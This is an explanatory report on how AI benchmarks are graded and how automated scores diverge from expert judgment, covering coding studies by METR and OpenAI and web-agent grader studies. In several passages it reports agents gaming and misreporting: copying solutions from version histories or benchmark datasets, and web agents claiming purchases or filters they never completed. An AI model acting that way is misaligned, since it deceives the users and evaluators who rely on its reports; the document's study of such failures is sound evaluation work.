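# Do the scoring distortions found in coding benchmarks also appear in other AI benchmarks?

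## How AI benchmarks are scored and how a score can mislead

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring an AI system's answers or actions. Developers use benchmarks to compare systems and track progress. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that the scores also shape decisions about release, funding and deployment.

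Most scores come from an automated grader, a program that scores the work without a person looking at it. In coding, software maintainers would reject many of the AI-written changes that pass such a grader. Scores in web and computer use, mathematics, science, law and other professional work may be too high in the same way, depending on how benchmarks in those fields are graded and what makes a score misleading.

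### Kinds of grader

A scripted grader consists of fixed checks. The simplest compares the system's final answer with a reference answer, either character by character or within some tolerance. For code, the checks are usually unit tests, which are small programs that run the code and test whether it behaves correctly. For an agent, an AI system that acts through software over many steps, the grader can inspect the results of its actions. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives WebArena and OSWorld as examples. WebArena sets tasks in a web browser. Its grader checks the page the agent ended on and, if the task changes data, the database behind the site, to confirm, for example, that an order was placed and not just that a confirmation page appeared. OSWorld covers a whole desktop computer, so its scripts examine files, application settings and databases.

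Fixed checks work only when someone can write down the right outcome in advance. A legal memo or a research plan has many acceptable forms, so developers increasingly use a model judge for such work, which is a language model that grades answers. Some judges are given only the task and either one answer to score or two to compare. Others also get a rubric, a written list of criteria that are each worth points. In *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level tasks, each rubric has 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints, and the judge also receives examples of experts' marking.

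The way a benchmark produces its rubric can affect how much its scores vary between runs. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran LiveMCPBench, a test of agents that call outside software tools, 23 times with the same agent and settings. The score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. On every run, a language model writes a new list of key points for each task, and a judge marks the agent's work against that list. Some of the spread must come from the agent, which did not act identically each time, so the range does not measure the judge's inconsistency alone. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark with narrow, self-contained rubric items, reports a cleaner test in which one model marked the same 30 answers five times. It gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 rubric items. This consistency is useful, but a consistent judge may still repeat the same mistake.

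The last option is human grading, in which an expert in the field, such as a mathematician or a lawyer, judges whether the work is acceptable. The same tasks can have both human and automated scores. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) cites GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI designed for expert reviewers to grade. The results the public sees commonly come from GDPval-AA, a version graded by a language model.

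### Why developers automate

Expert time is expensive. In the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, experts spent 89 hours reviewing 496 runs, or about 11 minutes per run. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a simplified model judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. Jev judged about 5,000 combinations of answer and criterion in 29 seconds, for about six cents. Conventional model judges cost more than Jev, but still far less than people.

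Another advantage of scripted graders is that they always give identical work the same score. *Matter to Mechanism* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated hypotheses in materials and battery research, uses scripted measures for its main score partly for this reason. These measures take under 90 seconds on an ordinary processor, whereas a model judge would cost an estimated $150 to $400 for each evaluation of 2,645 hypotheses.

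*Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026) used a model judge because it could mark many more submissions than people could. The judge's overall mark came within 10 per cent of the human one, but it is impossible to tell from that margin alone whether the judge marked too high or too low.

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, describes automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources, but adds that they cannot meet every evaluation objective. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a joint guide from nine countries and the European Union under the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that automation can also push evaluators toward what a machine can easily score, at the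 expense of what they wanted to measure.

### False passes, false fails and the signed gap

A false pass is work that an automated grader accepts but experts would reject, and a false fail is work that the grader rejects but experts would accept. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a false pass in τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. A customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without starting a return. The grader passed the run because the database was in the expected, unchanged state.

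The signed gap is the automated score minus the expert score on the same work. A positive gap means that the automated score is too high, and a negative gap that it is too low. To see what determines it, let N be the number of runs and B the number that both the grader and the experts accept. Then:

- automated score = (B + false passes) / N
- expert score = (B + false fails) / N
- signed gap = (false passes − false fails) / N

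B cancels in the subtraction, so the gap depends only on the difference between false passes and false fails. Agreement, the share of runs on which the grader and experts give the same verdict, equals 1 − (false passes + false fails) / N. Because agreement depends on the sum of the two types of error, it cannot show which type is more common.

In an invented example with 100 runs, the grader passes 60 and fails 40. The experts reject 15 of the passed runs and accept 5 of the failed ones. In the right-hand column, they reject 5 of the passed runs and accept 15 of the failed ones.

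| | Original case | Errors swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 45 | 55 |
| False passes | 15 | 5 |
| False fails | 5 | 15 |
| Both reject | 35 | 25 |
| Automated score | 60% | 60% |
| Expert score | 50% | 70% |
| Agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Signed gap | +10 points | −10 points |

Both columns have the same automated score and agreement, but the system is worse than its score in one column and better in the other. The gap between the automated score and the true score can't be larger than the share of disagreements, so at 80% agreement it can be anywhere from −20 to +20 points. A gap of zero doesn't prove that the grading is good, because 20 false passes and 20 false fails would cancel out.

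Real audits also show that a grader can do better on agreement, the usual measure, while its average score is off by just as much. On τ²-Bench, Vaghasiya and colleagues found 3 false passes and 8 false fails in 112 runs, which gives 90% agreement and a signed gap of −4.5 points. On Tool-Veritas, a benchmark they built themselves, the grader and the experts agreed in 401 of 420 runs, or 95.5%. All 19 disagreements were false fails, so the signed gap was again −4.5 points.

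The gap between automated and expert scores can also differ from one system to another. On Tool-Veritas, both the grader and the experts passed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 66 of 70 tasks. For MiniMax-M3, the grader passed 62 and the experts 66. The automated scores therefore put Sonnet four tasks ahead, although the experts passed both models on the same number of tasks. Four tasks out of 70 is a small difference, but many leaderboard differences are also small.

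Model judges can be too lenient or too strict. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge agreed with two human reviewers on 89.5% and 87.0% of rubric items, and most of its errors were false passes. The reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5%, so a gap of a point or two may reflect only the choice of reviewer. Rao and Callison-Burch mostly found the opposite pattern. On six of seven collections of essays, dialogues and answers with graded scales, Jev and three conventional judges all gave lower scores on average than the human raters, who may have followed conventions missing from the rubric.

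A second model judge may be a poor check on the first, because both may well make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the errors that Jev made with most confidence and found that 96.0% of the conventional judges' verdicts on those cases repeated the same wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the figure would have been about 50%.

### Four sources of distortion

A score can mislead for four different reasons, and only one of them is an error of grading in the strict sense.

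A score can mislead when the grader misjudges the work. Anthropic reports a case from CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. A researcher then found several faults, including that the grader penalized the answer "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". After repairs, the score rose to 95%. Strict number matching explains only part of the increase, because the repairs also fixed ambiguous tasks and gave the agent a less restrictive setup.

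A task or its answer key may be wrong. In a τ²-Bench task, a customer canceled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the key listed $1,628, which included flights the customer had just asked to cancel. The check worked as written, but any grader that relied on this key would mark the correct answer wrong.

A system may also earn its score through a shortcut or through contamination. A shortcut gets the points without doing what the task is meant to test. Contamination is exposure to the questions or answers during training or during the test itself. Kirgis and colleagues list coding agents that looked up a project's future state in its version history, and web agents that navigated to online copies of the benchmark's dataset. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) compares two students who both score 92% on an exam,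 one of whom had seen the answer key. Both exams were marked correctly, but the score is a poor guide to what the student who saw the key can do.

Finally, the task may differ from the real job. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this can make scores too high or too low. Scores can be too high because a task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train on, and because a sealed test environment leaves out much of the mess of ordinary work. Scores can be too low when an agent gets stuck on a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block bots) that a person on hand would have solved in seconds, or when the budget for each task is small.

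The boundaries between these sources depend on what the score is claimed to show. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish two inferences, from score to capability and from capability to real-world usefulness, and they place the software maintainers' rejections in the second. On that reading, the unit tests worked as intended and the maintainers applied a broader standard. But if a reader takes the benchmark score as the share of changes fit to use, the changes the maintainers rejected are false passes. Kirgis and colleagues call the distinction occasionally fluid.

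Expert re-grading also does not catch all four equally well. An expert who judges the work on its merits, without deferring to the key, will expose both bad grading and a bad key. A copied answer looks just like an honest one, so the expert usually needs the trajectory, the full record of what the agent reasoned, did and saw, to detect it. The expert will notice a mismatch between the task and the job only if they apply the standards of the job, and even then they can't see obstacles that the task leaves out.

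### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the broader problem long before AI researchers did. They use the term "construct" for a quantity that can't be measured directly, such as a personality trait, and "construct validity" for how well a test measures the construct it claims to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the core of the idea to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, more so than scores on tests of different abilities.

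In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply this to language models, treating a benchmark as a task and a scoring method that together stand in for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the scoring method is an exact match with the reference answer. They judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but ask for more care when people read its scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general. That broader reading would be open to doubt even if every answer were graded correctly.

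To find out what is common practice, the researchers started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They recorded how each benchmark defined its phenomenon, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims. On a sample of 46 articles that two people reviewed independently, the reviewers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so the percentages below are somewhat uncertain.

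In the review, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching at least in part, and 40.7% used nothing else. Model judges appeared in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to, and the reviewers' standard for evidence was generous, since it included a developer's argument that the design better captured what users want.

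Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their review covers only conference papers, so it misses benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review. The review also includes no articles from after 2024, so its 17.1% figure for model judges is a poor guide to current practice.

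## What was found in coding benchmarks

Coding benchmarks usually score a patch, a proposed change to a program's code, by running unit tests on it. Maintainers, the developers who decide which patches go into a project, also consider whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions, and comes with its own documentation and tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards on a small scale in August 2025 and on a larger one in March 2026.

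### A first comparison on 18 tasks

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year, on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks came from METR's trial of whether AI speeds up experienced developers and had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The developer who originally did each task had also written tests for it, which the model could not see.

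The model's patches passed these tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. The researchers then read 15 of the patches, leaving out runs in which the model had found the human solution on GitHub. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but none was ready to merge into the project.

| Problem found in the patch | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
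|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was associated with better core functionality but was a poor guide to anything else. All 15 patches had at least three of the five problems. They still had some value, since the researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took.

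This study was small and had no human patches for comparison. The graders were METR staff, not the projects' maintainers, and knew that an AI had written the code. Both projects also hold contributors to stricter standards than many software teams do. The study showed that false passes happen, but four test-passing patches are too few to estimate how often.

### Four maintainers review 296 patches

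The March 2026 study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a real bug report or request. A patch passes if it makes a set of failing tests succeed without breaking anything that worked before.

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, whose projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, and gave their main reason. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, although some may have guessed from the style. METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests, and asked them not to object to a lack of new tests. This request favored the models, since missing tests had been the most common fault in the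 patches that passed in 2025.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently differ in what they accept, and a raw acceptance rate would hold the models to a standard that about a third of these merged patches failed to meet. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate got an adjusted score of 50%. The automated scores needed no adjustment because all the human patches passed the tests.

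On average, the automated score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted maintainer score and 34.9 points higher than the unadjusted one. These gaps imply that the models' average scores were about 58% from the tests and 23% from the maintainers, or 33% after adjustment.

The unadjusted figure is the signed gap. The adjusted figure measures how far the models fall short of human work that has already proved good enough. It is reliable only if the maintainers were as strict with good AI patches as with good human ones. If they recognized some of the old human patches and approved them for that reason, 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

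The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. Even the low end of that range is well above zero, and the gap appeared in all three projects, from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest.

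A maintainer might reject a patch over one small detail but still think it nearly finished, so METR asked the maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable. Even when METR counted every patch they rated above 80% as passing, the automated score was 23.8 points higher before adjustment. Human patches did much better, with about 85% reaching that mark.

The difference looks larger still when METR converts scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. The exact numbers depend heavily on the curve METR fitted, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length.

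### Why the maintainers said no

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. The most serious was core functionality failure, where the patch did not fix the problem or had bugs of its own. The next most serious was breaking other code in the project, followed by poor code quality, such as being needlessly long or ignoring the project's conventions. A few rejections fit none of these categories.

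Maintainers rejected patches that passed the tests, either because they did not fix the bug or because the code worked but was ugly. The tests should have caught the first problem, but unit tests are not designed to catch the second, so better tests would close only part of the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments.

The mix of problems also changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in the patches that passed. Maintainers accepted few more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from its predecessor, but many patches went from failing the tests to having only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5, the only OpenAI model in the study, was clearly weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

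### Does the gap grow as models improve?

If automated scores rise faster than maintainers' acceptance, benchmarks will overstate progress as well as current performance. METR found some sign of this, with the adjusted maintainer score rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated one. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, which removed GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap between the two scores seemed to narrow.

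*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, drew a more dramatic conclusion from the same acceptance rates, that models had not become better programmers for over a year. The post fitted several lines to the data, each time leaving out one model and predicting its score from the others. A flat line predicted better than a rising one, with an error of 0.0100 against 0.0129. But with five models, a flat line can easily predict better even when there is real improvement, because one unusual score can distort the slope. The data can't show whether acceptance was rising slowly or not at all, so they can't show whether the gap was widening.

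### What the maintainers' verdicts leave out

Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after reading the maintainer's comments. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Its results, like the benchmark's scores, concern unassisted first attempts.

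A second limitation is that the size of the gap depends directly on METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks, and they found a false fail (a valid patch that failed the tests) in only one task. This gives the assumption some support, but the evidence is weak because METR did not choose the patches at random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of almost one in five.

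OpenAI had reason to think that false fails were more common. In February 2026 it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create, and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers had examined each of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve reliably in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. Some tests required a particular way of writing the solution, and others checked for features that the task description never mentioned. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the description, so a correct patch that used any other name would fail.

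The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI examined, which were ones that o3 often failed. Those errors affect 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or about 16%, well above the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

This is enough to shrink METR's gap but probably not to close it. Suppose the models in METR's study failed all of these flawed tasks, and maintainers would have accepted about 40% of the failed patches, the same share as for patches that passed. The gap would then fall from 34.9 points to about 28 before adjustment, and from 24.2 to about 15 after it, so the tests would still be too generous overall.

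OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was contamination. It found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the task, for some problems. Contamination can also hide flaws in the tests, because a model that has memorized the original solution can pass a test that would unfairly fail a model working from the description alone. For example, one task required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not mention, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that this parameter was added in a later version of the software.

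### Errors in both directions on SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI advised developers to move to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew this advice five months later. It did so in July 2026, after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks and concluding that about 30% of them were broken.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the audit worked. An automated filter read the task descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1% of the benchmark).

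The audit found four main kinds of flaw:

- Overly strict tests insist on details that the description leaves open, so they reject patches that work.
- Underspecified descriptions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce, and that a developer could not reasonably work out from the code.
- Misleading descriptions point toward the wrong behavior or contradict the tests.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so they accept incomplete patches.

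The first three problems mostly lower scores, and the last raises them. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents and a researcher. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that wrongly accepts a patch leaves no failure to investigate.

The audit counted faulty tasks, not wrong verdicts, so it does not show how far scores were off or in which direction. A broken task can still give the right result for a particular patch. The best published score on the public tasks was 80.3%, which leaves about 144 failures. If 200 tasks were broken, the top model must have passed at least 56 of them. Some of those passes may have been sound, while others may have come from tests that check too little or from copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly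 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' version histories.

OpenAI has not published its verdicts on individual tasks in either benchmark, as Ganhotra points out. Without them, outsiders can't recalculate the scores using only the sound tasks, which would be the simplest way to find out which error is larger.

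False fails seem to depend a good deal on how a developer builds a benchmark. For *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) wrote a program that searches tests for names and file locations that the task description does not give and the agent could not infer. In SWE-Milestone, another coding benchmark, 25 of 98 tasks had a test that contained such details. The affected parts of the code failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without the problem. In four more benchmarks, Ding found the problem in a third or more of the tasks where the descriptions were release notes or summaries by a language model, but in almost none where people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests. Removing the faulty tests from SWE-Milestone changed scores but barely affected the ranking of models, so a benchmark with many false fails may still be a fair guide to which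 model is better.

### Newer models and stricter graders

The models in METR's March study are more than a year old. Two recent benchmarks test current models using automated graders that include maintainers' requirements.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (2026) presented the first version of Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, hired more than 20 open-source maintainers to write tasks and grading criteria for their own projects. It reports 81% fewer false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro. *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, adds larger tasks and more criteria that a patch must meet to get any credit. Some of these criteria cover requirements that the request does not state, such as reusing the project's existing code or fixing a second occurrence of the same bug. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on this version with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra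 with 42.8%.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) reports higher scores for the same two models, 67.3% and 63.7%, on 100 tasks that also include conditions a maintainer would insist on. Nearly half of these tasks come with extra patches for testing the grader. Some patches solve the task in a different way, while others are low-effort or designed to trick the grader. Before a task goes into the benchmark, its grader must accept the valid solutions and reject the rest, which guards against both false fails and false passes.

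Neither benchmark updates METR's 24-point figure. Pigott selected tasks that current models find hard, and Cognition also aimed for difficult tasks, so a low score may reflect hard problems more than neglected standards. To measure the gap for these models, someone would have to score the same patches using both ordinary tests and maintainer review.

### The hypothesis for other fields

METR suspects that similar lessons apply to other benchmarks when people use them to judge how useful AI would be at work. It gives as examples GDPval-AA and UpBench, which draws on jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. METR had no data on either benchmark.

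METR's 2025 study attributes this to how developers train models. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks each answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. A model trained this way gets a lot of practice at tasks a program can check, such as writing code that runs correctly, and less at tasks a program can't easily check, such as writing clear documentation. Benchmarks with automated graders then mainly test the model's strengths.

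Another, simpler explanation doesn't involve training. Any test that covers only part of a job will pass some work that falls short elsewhere, whether a person or a model did it. In METR's study, all the human patches passed the tests, but maintainers still rejected 32% of them. They rejected about 60% of the AI patches that had passed. Training might account for the difference, but so might the fact that the human patches had already been reviewed and revised, while the models had one try.

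More recent work by METR fits the training explanation without confirming it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The training explanation predicts weakness at such work, but this weakness distorts a benchmark only if the automated grader fails to detect it.

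That depends on the grader, which may be different in other fields than in coding. A model judge can assess a report's clarity and good sense, which unit tests can't, so it could catch much of what they miss, or make new mistakes. METR also thought that if model judges gave useful feedback during training, models might catch up on the qualities that programs can't check. The hypothesis to test is that automated scores in other fields are higher than qualified people would give the same work, and that false fails are too few to cancel the difference.

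## Human re-grading of web and computer-use agents

If coding is typical, automated graders should also score web and computer-use agents too generously. Several research groups have tested this by having people re-grade automatically scored runs. These benchmarks use both scripted graders and model judges, and the results differ between the two.

### How the benchmarks score a run

A scripted grader has to inspect the result of the agent's work, so most benchmarks that use one run on websites or computers that the researchers control. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined five benchmarks with scripted graders. Two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, check the final state of a website or a desktop computer. WebArena can also compare the agent's answer with a reference text, or the final web address with the expected one. The other three are:

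- VisualWebArena sets tasks that depend on pictures, such as finding a product by its appearance, and adds checks on images.
- WorkArena uses ServiceNow, a platform for office workflows, and inspects the records that the agent should have changed.
- AssistantBench sends agents onto the open web but asks only questions with a fixed answer, which its grader compares with a reference.

Researchers can't inspect a live website's database, and its pages change too often for fixed checks to keep working. WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 real sites, therefore uses a model to judge each run as a success or failure. The model receives screenshots and the agent's final answer, but no list of the agent's actions.

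A script accepts only the outcomes its author foresaw, so it may fail an agent that found another good solution. A model judge isn't limited to those outcomes, but it may accept an agent's false report that the work is done.

### Scripts and judges on the same runs

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of grader with human reviewers on 1,302 trajectories. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, all long superseded. The tasks came from WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena and WorkArena++, a harder version of WorkArena. Six web-agent researchers reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and decided whether each agent had achieved its goal. A second person re-labeled GPT-4o's WebArena runs and agreed with the original labels on 89.3%.

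The benchmarks' own scripts had a precision of 83.8%, meaning that the experts agreed with 83.8% of the passes the scripts gave. Their recall was only 55.9%, so they failed 44.1% of the attempts that the experts passed. Of the 12 model judges, GPT-4o reading a text outline of the final page had the highest precision, at 69.8%, with a recall of 83.1%.

Dividing a grader's recall by its precision gives the ratio of runs it passed to runs the experts passed. By this measure, the scripts counted about 33% fewer successes than the experts did, and the judge counted about 19% more.

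The size of the error varied from model to model, as the success rates on WebArena show:

| Model | Experts | Scripts | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The scripts lowered Claude's score by 24.3 points but Qwen2.5-VL's by only 3.8. As a result of this uneven scoring, they ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, whereas the experts had GPT-4o nine points ahead. The judge also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, because it scored Qwen2.5-VL much too high. The percentages imply 78 tasks for each of these two models, so Qwen2.5-VL led by three tasks according to the scripts and by two according to the judge. The scripts also changed the order at the top on VisualWebArena, where the experts gave GPT-4o 35.9% and Claude 28.3%, but the scripts gave them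 17.4% and 23.9%. On WorkArena++, however, the judge scored two of the four models lower than the experts did.

Many of the scripts' false fails had trivial causes. In one WebArena task, the agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. One agent answered in a full sentence that the park closest to Portland is Acadia National Park, and the script marked the answer wrong because it accepted only the name.

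The judge's false passes often came from accepting the agent's claims. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the right cereal and stopped without buying it, but the judge described a completed purchase. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim.

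### Were the experts too lenient?

Those comparisons treat the experts' verdicts as correct. In the Microsoft Research study *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had an expert re-examine 30 of the runs that Lù and colleagues' annotators had labeled as successes. Under the Microsoft team's guidelines, 8 of the 30 looked like failures. In one of these, the agent was supposed to open the listing whose picture was a desktop screenshot but opened one with a phone screenshot.

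If that rate held for all 100 runs that the experts labeled successes, about 73 would remain, not far above the 67 that the scripts counted. But with a sample of only 30, the true rate of doubtful labels could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%. At 14% the scripts would still be clearly too strict, while at 44% they would be too generous. The expert also checked only runs that the agent had ended itself, and only those labeled successes, so the check could not find labels that were too harsh.

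The same correction makes the model judge look worse, since its 119 successes would be compared with 73. The finding that this judge was too lenient therefore remains true under a stricter human standard, but the finding that the scripts were too strict depends partly on lenient human grading.

### Judges that work from screenshots

By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) suspected that the tasks were too easy and that the judge was too lenient.

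To test the tasks, the researchers built a deliberately simple agent that writes a Google query, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there, without doing anything else on the site. Human graders judged that it solved 51% of 100 WebVoyager tasks. The answers were correct, so this was not a grading error, but the benchmark is meant to test how well agents operate websites, and about half of these tasks could be solved with a web search.

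The researchers then assembled Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. The search agent solved 22% of a 100-task sample, including about half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones. Six full web agents attempted all 300 tasks and were told not to use Google. At least two people labeled each run, and a third settled disagreements. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%, while the other four agents managed about 30%. One of those four, Browser Use, had reported 89% on WebVoyager. The two results come from different tasks, rules and grading, so the drop doesn't measure the judge's error.

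WebVoyager's judging method agreed with the human labels on 73.9% of runs when GPT-4o was the judge, and on 78.7% with the reasoning model o4-mini. A main cause of error was that agents' final answers often described things that had not happened, and the judge passed the runs because of those answers.

Xue and colleagues designed a replacement, WebJudge, that ignores the agent's final answer. A model lists the key requirements of the task, then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the most relevant ones. It gives a verdict based on the task, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of the agent's actions. Selecting screenshots matters for long runs, because Operator often produced more than 100 of them and the older judges became less accurate as runs grew longer.

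| Agent | People | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| Agreement with people | | 83.6% | 85.7% |
| Average size of gap | | 7.8 points | 3.8 points |

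WebJudge scored all six agents too high with GPT-4o and too low with o4-mini, which the average gap doesn't show. The procedure was identical, so a judge's design alone doesn't determine whether its scores are too high or too low. The size of the error also varied by agent. With o4-mini, WebJudge scored Claude Computer Use 3.7 9 points too low but Operator only 3 points too low, which widened Operator's lead from 5 points to 11.

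The o4-mini version was also strict on other tasks. When Xue and colleagues ran it on Lù and colleagues' trajectories, it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33.3% on WebArena, close to the scripts' 30.8% and far below the experts' 55.1%.

### Reviewing only the failures

Some developers add human review to an automated score, which can make the score less accurate. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) compared how 11 published WebVoyager results were produced. Browser Use's developers had an automated grader sort runs into successes, failures and unknowns. People then checked only the failures and unknowns.

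Reviewing only the failures turns false fails into passes but leaves every false pass in place. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the new score exceeds the expert score by the fraction of runs that are false passes, so it is never too low. In the earlier invented example, such a review would raise the published score from 60% to 65%, although the expert score was 50%.

Developers also changed the tasks. Browser Use's team removed 55 tasks as impossible, although many were just difficult. The team behind another agent, Skyvern, changed a request for a five-star recipe to one rated at least 4.5 stars. Three of the 11 results, including OpenAI's 87% for Operator, were reported without a full account of who or what graded the tasks and how many people checked each one.

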